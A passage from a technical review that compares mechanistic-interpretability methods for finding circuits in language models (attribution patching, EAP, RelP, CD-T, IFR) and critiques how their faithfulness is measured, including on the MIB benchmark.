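| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Factual | Gemma 2 2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
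| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Factual | Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

One step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. It increased the error for Pythia-410M on IOI, where the patch was too large for a single step. With five steps, the correction removed most of the error on IOI in the other models, but little of the error on factual completion.

Zhang and Wang say that one step reduces the error on the five most important attention heads by 72% to 90%. But those figures match their separate results for the median error over all heads. On the top five, the error fell by more than 62% in only one of the 14 combinations.

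The remaining error may not come from curvature alone. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients on one head at a time, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For Pythia-410M on IOI, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On factual completion, 10 steps gave almost the same errors as the five-step correction. If smaller steps don't help, the experiment probably has another source of error.

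Zhang and Wang describe calculating the correction for every component at once, with two backward passes per prompt. This is fast, but it adds interactions between components to each score. In y = x × x, overwriting one edge alone lowers y by 6, and the plain gradient gets this right. The combined calculation instead gives each edge a score of 4, as does EAP-IG, which Zhang and Wang criticise for mixing in interactions. Calculating the correction separately for each component avoids this but takes much longer. It is unclear which version produced the errors in the table.

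The correction helps less with finding circuits than with reducing error. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it left the overall ranking of heads almost unchanged, but the estimated top 20 then included all of the true top 20 heads, up from 19. Head 4.11, a previous-token head that ranks 7th by exact patching, showed the clearest improvement. It moved from 27th to 12th, although its corrected score was still only about half its true effect.

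### Does the correction match RelP?

Nobody seems to have compared the two directly. Zhang and Wang left RelP out because it scores components at a different level of detail, and their percentage errors can't be converted into correlations.

They did test a related method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). Like RelP, this method freezes the normalisation divisor and divides the gradient where the model multiplies two inputs. It also softens the attention weights during the backward pass to reduce gradient cancellation. It was significantly worse than the plain gradient in 12 of 13 combinations, though it did better in the small Pythia-410M test. RelP's high correlations on IOI may therefore not hold for individual heads or other tasks.

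The second-order correction has a better theoretical basis than RelP as an estimate of patching, since smaller steps should bring it closer to the exact effect. RelP's rules have no such guarantee. However, RelP needs no more compute than attribution patching, while the correction took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on GPT-2 Small.

### Using a few exact measurements

On a single prompt, the gradient's errors tend to have the same sign. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, therefore patch a small sample of components and add the median error to every unmeasured estimate. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

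With 256 exact measurements per layer, this method reduced the average error on MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The total error was then about 1% of the total effect. On Gemma, the method was also more accurate than the second-order corrections at the settings tested.

Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on a few prompts can correct a component's average score on others. This correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The tests did not include RelP, whose errors might follow a different pattern.

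All these tests patch one component at a time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate individual scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit. In IOI, a method that matched patching perfectly could still leave out the backup name movers, which contribute little until the name movers are removed.

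## Do the circuits still do the task when the rest of the model is ablated?

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit can do the task on its own. A circuit with the same heads that human analysts found may still fail this test. In tests by CD-T's developers, CD-T needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model. In CircuitKIT, EAP does better than CD-T when the ablation uses counterfactual values and worse when it uses zeros.

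### CD-T and EAP at different circuit sizes

Hsu and colleagues ranked the attention heads with each method, before any pruning, and added them to a circuit one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. At each circuit size, they ablated the remaining heads, left the MLP blocks running and measured faithfulness. They also added heads in random order as a baseline.

CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks (IOI, Greater-than and docstring completion). But circuits found by hand were more faithful than circuits of the same size from either method. CD-T can have a high AUC and still produce less faithful circuits than those found by hand, because missing one or two important heads can lower faithfulness a lot.

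Hsu and colleagues show these results as curves and don't state how many heads each method needed, so the size of CD-T's lead is unclear. They claim that CD-T needs fewer heads than "the baselines", but the baselines here are only EAP and random selection. They left out ACDC to save time, although they had already run it at many tolerances for their AUC comparison. They could have measured the faithfulness of those circuits with little extra computation and plotted each as a point.

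### Why faithfulness can exceed 1

A circuit can score higher than the full model if it leaves out heads that lower the score. Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.5. If the effects are additive and the fully ablated model scores 0, the full model scores 3.5. A circuit with all the helpful heads and no negative ones then has a faithfulness of 5/3.5 ≈ 1.43.

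A circuit can also score exactly 1 when it is incomplete. In this example, a circuit with helpful heads worth 3.5 matches the full model's score, although it lacks the other helpful heads and all of the negative ones. Adding more helpful heads raises its faithfulness above 1, and it returns to 1 only when the negative heads are added too.

The number of heads needed to first reach 1 is therefore a limited measure, since it would favor a method that ranked all the negative heads last. This probably doesn't explain CD-T's lead, because both CD-T and EAP can rank negative heads highly. But a curve that reaches 1 early and then rises to 1.4 matches the model less well than one that reaches 1 later and stays there. CMD would account for this because it averages the distance from 1 over many circuit sizes.

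### CD-T against random circuits

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether CD-T's circuits could have reached their faithfulness by luck. The test comes from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. It works as follows:

1. Draw random circuits of a chosen size.
2. Count how often the candidate circuit is more faithful than a random one.
3. Choose a fraction q*, and check whether the candidate wins often enough to rule out a true win rate below q*.

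Hsu and colleagues set q* to 0.8 and used the most faithful CD-T circuit for each task. The IOI circuit contained 0.4% of the heads, counting each head separately at each token position. The Greater-than circuit contained 5.5% of the heads, and the docstring completion circuit contained 31.3%. The CD-T circuits passed the test when compared with random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model on IOI and Greater-than, and up to 80% on docstring completion.

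The abstract's claim that CD-T's circuits are "80% more faithful" than random circuits is a misreading of q*. A q* of 0.8 means the circuit is more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, by any margin. If every random circuit had a faithfulness of 0.50 and CD-T's had 0.51, CD-T's circuit would be more faithful than all of them, but only by 2%.

The sample also seems too small for the claim. Hsu and colleagues say that they repeated the sampling 10 times. If this means 10 random circuits of each size, even 10 wins out of 10 would not rule out a true win rate of 80% or lower at the usual 5% significance level, because a circuit with an 80% win rate would win all 10 comparisons about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ruling that out would take at least 14 wins in a row.

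Random circuits are also easy to beat, even when they are large. On IOI, a random 60% of the heads at each position would include all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads at the end of the sentence only about 3% of the time (0.6⁷ = 0.028). Backup heads can compensate for some missing heads, but most random circuits will still lack something important. Passing the test shows that CD-T chooses heads better than chance, but not that it chooses them better than EAP, because the published test covers only CD-T.

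Shi and colleagues designed this as one of their more flexible tests. They also have three strict ones, which they applied to the hand-found circuits:

| Strict test | What an ideal circuit should do | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full model on about half of the prompts and lose on the other half | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with scores unrelated to the full model's | Fails | Fails | Fails |
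| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as a randomly added one | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Two circuits hard-coded into small models passed all three tests, so passing is possible. Hsu and colleagues did not apply the strict tests to CD-T's circuits. Those circuits would probably fail the equivalence test too, since the hand-found circuits were more faithful at equal size.

### High faithfulness with low accuracy

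The docstring results show that a circuit can keep most of the average score but get many answers wrong. The table lists the scores that Hsu and colleagues report, along with faithfulness, which they don't. For CD-T, faithfulness is (3.235 + 2.095) / (3.661 + 2.095) = 5.330/5.756 = 0.93.

| Docstring circuit | Heads | Task score | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32 | 3.661 | 1 | 100% |
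| Hand-found, augmented | 11 | 3.524 | 0.98 | 66% |
| CD-T | 9 or 10 | 3.235 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Hand-found, original | 8 | 2.884 | 0.87 | 54% |
| All heads ablated | 0 | −2.095 | 0 | 0% |

The test uses only prompts that the full model answers correctly. On these prompts, CD-T's circuit loses 7% of the score range but gets 43% of the answers wrong. The circuits found by hand have the same problem.

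The likely reason is that the task score compares the correct argument only with the other argument names. If every wrong answer were another argument name, the score on those prompts would be zero or lower, and the other 57% of prompts would have to average at least 3.235/0.57 = 5.7 to produce the reported mean. That is far above the full model's 3.661. It is more plausible that the ablated model often predicts a token that isn't an argument name. The circuit would then be good at choosing between the names but bad at making a name the most likely next token, a failure the task score doesn't measure.

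On the Greater-than task, CD-T's circuit does well on both measures. It scores 0.761 and gets 98.1% of the answers right, while the full model scores 0.817 and gets 99.2% right. The heads found by hand score 0.768 and get 98.9% right.

CD-T's exact faithfulness on Greater-than is uncertain because the score printed for the fully ablated model, −2.095, is below the lowest possible score of −1. CD-T's faithfulness would be 0.98 with the printed score, 0.97 if the true score were −1, and 0.93 if it were 0.

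Even if the wrong value were also used in the faithfulness curves, CD-T would still reach 1 before EAP, because faithfulness equals 1 exactly when the circuit and the full model have the same score, whatever the ablated model's score. The error would change the curves only where faithfulness is not 1.

### RelP's feature circuits in Pythia-70M

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP's circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. An error term holds the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

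They used three kinds of prompt:

- "The athlete that the managers" needs a plural verb, such as "like", to agree with "managers".
- "The athlete that the managers like" needs a singular verb, such as "does", to agree with "athlete".
- "The secretaries near the cars" needs "have", to agree with "secretaries".

They scored the features with RelP and with integrated gradients at 10 steps, kept those above a threshold and mean-ablated the rest. The two methods found about equally faithful circuits, although RelP takes far less computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients on the neuron circuits and on feature circuits without the error terms from attention and MLP blocks.

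They also measured completeness, which they defined as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so the ideal value is 0. Removing a few features greatly reduced the model's performance, while a similar drop required removing hundreds of neurons. The choice between features and neurons mattered more than the choice between RelP and integrated gradients.

Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the circuits depend partly on information that the autoencoders' features don't capture.

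This experiment does not include ordinary attribution patching, which takes the same number of passes as RelP. RelP's better estimates of patching effects on IOI might lead to more faithful circuits, but the Pythia results can't show this without that comparison. They do show that RelP can replace integrated gradients on this task while using less compute.

### Relevance scores for single weights

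Layer-wise relevance propagation, the source of RelP's coefficients, can also score individual weights. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used it to find IOI circuits in OPT-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. For each of six sets of 128 IOI sentences, they scored the weights, then measured accuracy as they set more of the lowest-scoring ones to zero.

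Wanda is a pruning method that scores a weight using its value and the activations it acts on. Pruning by relevance or Wanda could remove many more weights than pruning by gradients or neuron activations before accuracy fell, and relevance did best overall. Pruning whole neurons or attention heads instead of single weights generally meant keeping a larger share of the model.

Wanda did slightly better than relevance on most measures when Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half of the weights in three Llama models to make them smaller for general use. This fits the idea that relevance is most useful for finding the parts of a model that a particular task depends on, because it starts from the model's output on that task.

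These IOI results are weak evidence of how relevance compares with ACDC, EAP or CD-T, because the experiment did not include them. The main test with single weights also pruned only the MLP blocks, whereas the IOI circuit found by hand in GPT-2 Small consists of attention heads. Accuracy doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, since a circuit can get as many answers right as the model while failing on different prompts.

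### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The studies so far used different ablations, so their scores are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reported that the hand-found IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested that circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, they found scores from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the ablation.

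Several choices affected the result:

- **Heads or edges.** Ablating the edges outside the circuit gave much higher scores than ablating the heads outside it.
- **The replacement.** Values from a sentence with three unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over many such sentences. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- **Token positions.** Keeping each head only at the positions where the circuit uses it gave higher scores than keeping or ablating it at every position.
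- **The average.** Faithfulness rose as the average used for ablation covered more sentences.
- **The order of names.** The circuit did better on sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary") than on those that name the indirect object first.

The original description of the circuit specifies both edges and positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it at that level of detail, the median score was well over 100%, compared with the 87% that people usually quote.

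The percentage also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 150%)/2 = 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores.

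The percentages also varied widely across prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. But the spread among ordinary prompts means that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

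Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation helps define the task. Replacing a component's value with its counterfactual value, taken from a sentence with unrelated names, preserves the information that a name should come next, whereas zero ablation removes it. To pass under zero ablation, a circuit therefore has to compute that the next word is a name as well as identify the right one. A circuit tested with counterfactual values only has to identify the right name.

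Miller and colleagues showed that ACDC had seemed to fail with counterfactual activations on tiny hard-coded transformers because its results were compared with a reference circuit based on a different ablation. One of these models calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An edge in its reference circuit carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt of a given length. Replacing this edge's value with a counterfactual one changes nothing, so ACDC deletes the edge, even though setting it to zero breaks the model. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to contain only the edges needed under counterfactual ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

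### Patching and zero ablation rank the methods differently

Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues as evidence that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Miller and colleagues' main experiments measure how a given circuit's score changes, but CircuitKIT's own results do show such a reversal.

Seth and colleagues tested each method's IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small in two ways. In the patching test, they replaced the edges outside the circuit with their counterfactual values. In the zero-ablation test, they set every head and MLP block outside the circuit to zero. In both tests, a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the original prompt, and 0 means it matches the full model on the counterfactual prompt.

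| Method | Uses counterfactual prompts in CircuitKIT | Patching | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Yes | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| ACDC | Yes | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | No | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| IBCircuit | No | 0.490 | 0.709 |

EAP beats CD-T under patching but loses to it under zero ablation. EAP-GP drops from a tie for first place to fifth. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.2, and is positive only because ACDC comes last in both.

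The four methods that use counterfactual prompts all do better under patching, and the other two do better under zero ablation. This fits how the methods choose components. EAP gives a low score to a component whose activation is the same on both prompts, even if the model can't work without it. Patching such a component has no effect, so leaving it out of the circuit doesn't change the result of the patching test. But zero ablation removes the component's activation, which can break the model.

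CD-T, which runs without counterfactual prompts here, doesn't have this limitation. Its circuit kept all 12 MLP blocks, which is a big advantage under zero ablation because GPT-2 Small can't do IOI without them. These results suggest that each method does best when the ablation resembles its own way of scoring, but they come from one run of each method on one task, so the pattern needs more testing.

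The original version of CD-T, which scores deviations from an average, fits this explanation. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, its circuits tended to be more faithful under mean ablation than under zero ablation on Greater-than and docstring completion, and about equally faithful under both on IOI.

A circuit can also score well under patching but fail at the task under zero ablation. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, an EAP circuit of individual channels and neurons scored 0.893 under patching and −0.350 under zero ablation. With the rest of the model zeroed, its logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Seth and colleagues tested EAP-IG circuits in six models on IOI and Greater-than. Scores were between 0.91 and 1 under patching and between 0.24 and 1 under zero ablation.

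They found an even larger gap for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Under patching, it recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Under zero ablation, its score was −2.61, which means the isolated circuit's output favoured complying with the harmful requests. The circuit controls refusal when the rest of the model is running normally on a harmless request, but it can't produce refusal by itself.

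Ablating with counterfactual values is more relevant for comparing circuits that choose between "Mary" and "John", because it keeps what the two kinds of sentence have in common. Zero ablation is more relevant for someone who wants to delete the rest of the model. Without knowing which ablation was used, a reader can't tell from a faithfulness score whether the circuit can choose between the names when that shared information is kept, or whether it can do the task with the rest of the model deleted.

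### How much of the model did the circuits keep?

The CircuitKIT circuits were probably very large, with about 109 of GPT-2 Small's 156 components. For the IOI comparison, Seth and colleagues give only a sparsity of 0.3, which could mean either keeping or removing 30% of the components. Their other experiments show that it means removing 30%, because with the same setting they kept 371 of 528 heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-1B and 256 of 364 in the Qwen model.

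Testing a circuit that contains 70% of the model is a lenient way to check whether a method can find the few components that matter. EAP-IG's IOI circuit scored only 2.1 times as high as a randomly selected circuit of the same size.

In a separate example run, EAP-IG kept 46 components, or 29% of the model, and scored 0.970 under patching and 0.332 under zero ablation. The patching score was almost as high as with 109 components, but the zero-ablation score was less than half as high, though the settings may have differed in other ways. All three EAP methods score 1.000 under patching with 109 components, so the test is too easy to separate them at that size, and smaller circuits would make the differences visible.

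Seth and colleagues may also have capped the faithfulness scores at 1. None of the scores in the main comparisons is above 1, and many are exactly 1.000, although circuits that leave out negative heads often exceed 1. CircuitKIT has an option to clip scores to between 0 and 1. Seth and colleagues say they kept negative values, but that doesn't rule out a cap on high ones. If they did cap them, a score of 1.000 could mean either that a circuit matches the model or that it overshoots.

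Fixing the number of components causes a different problem for ACDC, which selects edges and has no fixed circuit size. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's scores of 0.208 and 0.039 to the conversion from edges to components rather than to the search. ACDC's 15 top-ranked components included no MLP blocks. If most MLP blocks were also missing from the full circuit, that alone could explain why it failed under zero ablation.

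Khadka's IOI result supports this explanation, since the 211 edges ACDC itself chose were faithful there, though by a measure based on KL divergence. Running CircuitKIT's two tests on ACDC's original edges would show how much of the low score comes from the conversion.

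## Which methods do best on a shared benchmark and in larger models?

The comparisons so far used different ablations, circuit sizes and baselines, and many tested no model larger than GPT-2 Small. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes these choices and includes a model with 8 billion parameters. On that model, RelP does about as well as EAP, and IFR does far worse than either. CD-T doesn't seem to have an MIB score.

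### What MIB measures

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the four tasks that MIB uses to test circuits:

- IOI, the choice between "Mary" and "John".
- Arithmetic, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) whose prompts contain the answer. One prompt states that a box is brown, asks what color a box is and offers four colors.
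- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses a model only on tasks where the model's accuracy is at least 75%, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task. GPT-2 Small qualifies only for IOI.

MIB pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. The task score is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct on the counterfactual prompt. To test a circuit, MIB sets everything outside the circuit to its value on the counterfactual prompt, then measures faithfulness. It tests nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The full model, whose faithfulness is 1, is the tenth point.

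Two scores summarise the resulting curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Here is an invented curve with fewer points:

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

To get CMD, average the distances at the two ends of each interval and multiply by the interval's width:

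0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15

The same calculation with the faithfulness values gives a CPR of 1.01. This is close to the CPR of a circuit that matches the model at every size, because the overshoot at 20% and 50% offsets the shortfall at smaller sizes. CMD counts both the overshoot and the shortfall as errors.

This arithmetic also explains why random rankings score about 0.75 on most models. Random circuits are evidently no more faithful with half of the edges than with none. If faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 50%, the first half of the range contributes 0.5 to the score and the second half contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

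Small circuits have little influence on either score. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slaying the Hydra* that the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method already does well. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely up to 2% of the edges, then improve steadily until they are perfect from 5% on. Its CMD is 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.035, which would be a good score on most of the benchmark. This is a serious weakness in the scores because people usually want a circuit small enough to understand.

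### EAP, EAP-IG and a model with a known circuit

MIB includes both versions of EAP-IG, one that blends the inputs and one that blends only the activation it is scoring. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the input version as the best of the original methods overall.

The input version of EAP-IG beats EAP more consistently on CPR than on CMD. In the results that Arad and colleagues list, it has a higher CPR in all 11 combinations of task and model, but its CMD is better in four, worse in three and tied in four. The largest CMD difference is on IOI in Qwen, where EAP-IG scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. In Llama, the largest model, EAP has the better CMD on MCQA and ARC Challenge, so the extra gradient steps don't reliably improve CMD there.

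MIB also includes a fifth model, from the InterpBench collection. Researchers trained it to use a particular circuit, so the edges a method finds can be checked against that circuit instead of one found by hand. Scores on this model are ROC AUCs, so higher is better.

| Method | AUC on the InterpBench model |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 |
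| EAP with counterfactual activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |

The input version of EAP-IG comes last among the real methods, despite its strong faithfulness scores elsewhere. EAP with averages beats EAP with counterfactual values, although its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small is worse (0.29 against 0.03). Results from one model aren't enough to establish which method finds true circuits best, but they do show that a good CMD doesn't guarantee a good AUC. Neither Arad and colleagues nor the RelP test described next gives an InterpBench score for IFR, CD-T or RelP.

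### RelP and IFR on Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on MIB in 2026 by putting its coefficients into the benchmark's code for EAP and EAP-IG. They averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives CMD scores, including the baseline scores they copied from the original benchmark.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
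| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP with averages | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| IFR | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
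| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

These results don't support Arora and colleagues' claim that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP is ahead of every other method only on ARC Challenge. It ties for first on IOI and arithmetic and comes second to EAP on MCQA. On ARC Easy, it is behind both EAP and the input version of EAP-IG, although Arora and colleagues describe it as second-best.

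The averages don't show a clear difference between RelP and EAP either. The rounded scores average 0.080 for EAP and 0.084 for RelP, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

The comparison also somewhat favours RelP, because Arora and colleagues report only its best variant, without saying which it was. If it was the variant built on EAP-IG, it took several backward passes instead of one, and RelP would have lost its speed advantage over EAP-IG.

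Copied baseline scores add further uncertainty because MIB scores can change a lot when someone reruns a method. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) got a CMD of 0.18 for EAP-IG on MCQA in Qwen, compared with 0.08 in the original benchmark. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the baselines exactly. A gap of a few hundredths between RelP and a copied score is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

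None of this can explain IFR's result, which is worse than random on IOI and about the same as random on ARC Challenge. Its CMD of 0.83 is also above 0.75, the score a method would get if its circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to half the model. If MIB joins the points with straight lines, as the random scores suggest, IFR's circuits must have a faithfulness below 0 or above 2 at some sizes. A negative value would mean that keeping IFR's edges pushed the model further towards the wrong name than keeping no edges.

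Mondorf and colleagues tried IFR too, on smaller models. They found it clearly weaker than EAP-IG and left it out of their final methods.

### Is the benchmark fair to IFR?

MIB tests every circuit by substituting activations from a counterfactual prompt, which IFR doesn't use. IFR can therefore fill part of its edge limit with edges that carry the same information on the original and counterfactual prompts, and keeping those edges doesn't improve its result on this test.

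Like IFR, EAP with averages doesn't use counterfactual activations, but MIB still tests it with them. Its average CMD in Llama is 0.15, so losing the counterfactual activations raises EAP's CMD by about 0.07. IFR's CMD is 0.51 higher than EAP's, so most of that gap probably has another cause.

The most likely cause is that IFR doesn't use the task score, whereas EAP with averages still does. Nobody seems to have tried Ferrando and Voita's subtraction of a contrasting set on MIB, though MIB's counterfactual prompts could be used as that set.

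IFR's scores are also scaled differently from the other methods'. Mondorf and colleagues note that the importances of the edges into any one node add up to 1, so an edge into an irrelevant component can score as high as an edge into a crucial one. To handle this, they normalised the other methods' scores in the same way and built circuits backwards from the output, adding only edges into components already in the circuit.

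I read the IFR scores as evidence that its raw rankings are bad at isolating a contrast between two answers. The scores don't show that its routes are meaningless, since in GPT-2 Small those routes contain many of the known IOI heads.

### Why CD-T would start at a disadvantage

Neither the RelP test nor the tables from Arad and colleagues include CD-T. The way MIB measures circuit size would probably lower CD-T's score if it were entered.

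CD-T selects whole heads, and MIB counts a whole component as all of its outgoing edges. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges can include only one or two average components. Under the same limit, an edge method can include a few important connections from each of many heads.

This effect is large in the Llama results, where attribution patching on whole components has an average CMD of 0.45 and EAP, its counterpart for edges, has 0.08. A poor score for CD-T could therefore reflect its choice of units more than its decomposition. Comparing CD-T with attribution patching on whole components would be fairer than comparing it with EAP.

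CD-T should have less trouble than IFR with the counterfactual prompts, because MIB could supply the examples needed to compute CD-T's averages. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) develops a version of CD-T that doesn't use counterfactuals, for adapting models to languages with little training data. That version might share some of IFR's problems.

Running time is another obstacle, since CD-T's first round alone would need 1,024 decompositions, one for each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B.

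### RelP on individual neurons

RelP's results are much stronger when the components are single neurons. Arora and colleagues tested it on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four types of sentence. For each type, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it, with mean ablation. The baseline was the version of integrated gradients that interpolates only the activation being scored.

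With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, and the test counts each one separately at every token. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten. RelP didn't help with sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream.

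Part of the small circuit size comes from the choice of neurons rather than from RelP. Arora and colleagues scored neurons inside the MLP block, before its last linear map, whereas earlier work had usually scored the entries of the block's output vector. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller even with integrated gradients. The difference in neuron choice may explain why the Pythia-70M experiment needed so many more neurons than features, while in Llama neuron circuits and feature circuits are about equally compact.

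The test appears to leave the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. Information about whether the subject is singular or plural has to reach the verb's position, and MLP neurons can't move it there by themselves.

RelP also did better than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues replaced the counterfactual prompts with a zero baseline, and when they tested the circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. These results matter for tasks where nobody can write a good counterfactual prompt.

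For connections between neurons, they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and compared three ways of ranking the edges. RelP did best when they blocked indirect routes through other MLPs. It kept over 80% of the task score with about 100,000 edges, which is still far too many for a person to read. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but it is closer to 20% of the 500,000 edges they say are possible.

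RelP's advantage may be larger in the neuron test than on MIB for two reasons. First, MIB scores connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, while the neuron test depends more on the nonlinear operations inside MLP blocks, where RelP improves on the plain gradient. Second, the neuron test doesn't include plain attribution patching. On MIB, plain EAP matched RelP, while EAP-IG was slightly behind. Without the plain baseline, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from RelP's rules and how much from dropping integrated gradients.

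Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace how the chat version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP selected 257 neurons for that prompt. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, scaling the activations changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. This suggests that RelP finds neurons that affect a larger model's answers, but no other method was tested on the same task.

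### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, none of them a relevance or decomposition method. IFR was the closest to one, but Mondorf and colleagues had already dropped it.

Their team averaged the scores of several methods. Their best entry, a hybrid ensemble, combined EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. Edge pruning learns a mask that sets how much of each edge to keep, which takes much more computation than scoring the edges once. They started edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores and trained the mask for 1,000 steps.

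Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They removed edges whose scores were inconsistent across resampled data, reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy search with an exact optimisation. The third team scored whole paths through the model. On IOI, its method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen.

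The table shows results on the private test set for the three combinations that Mondorf and colleagues describe as mandatory.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2 IOI | Qwen IOI | Qwen MCQA | CPR: GPT-2 IOI | Qwen IOI | Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
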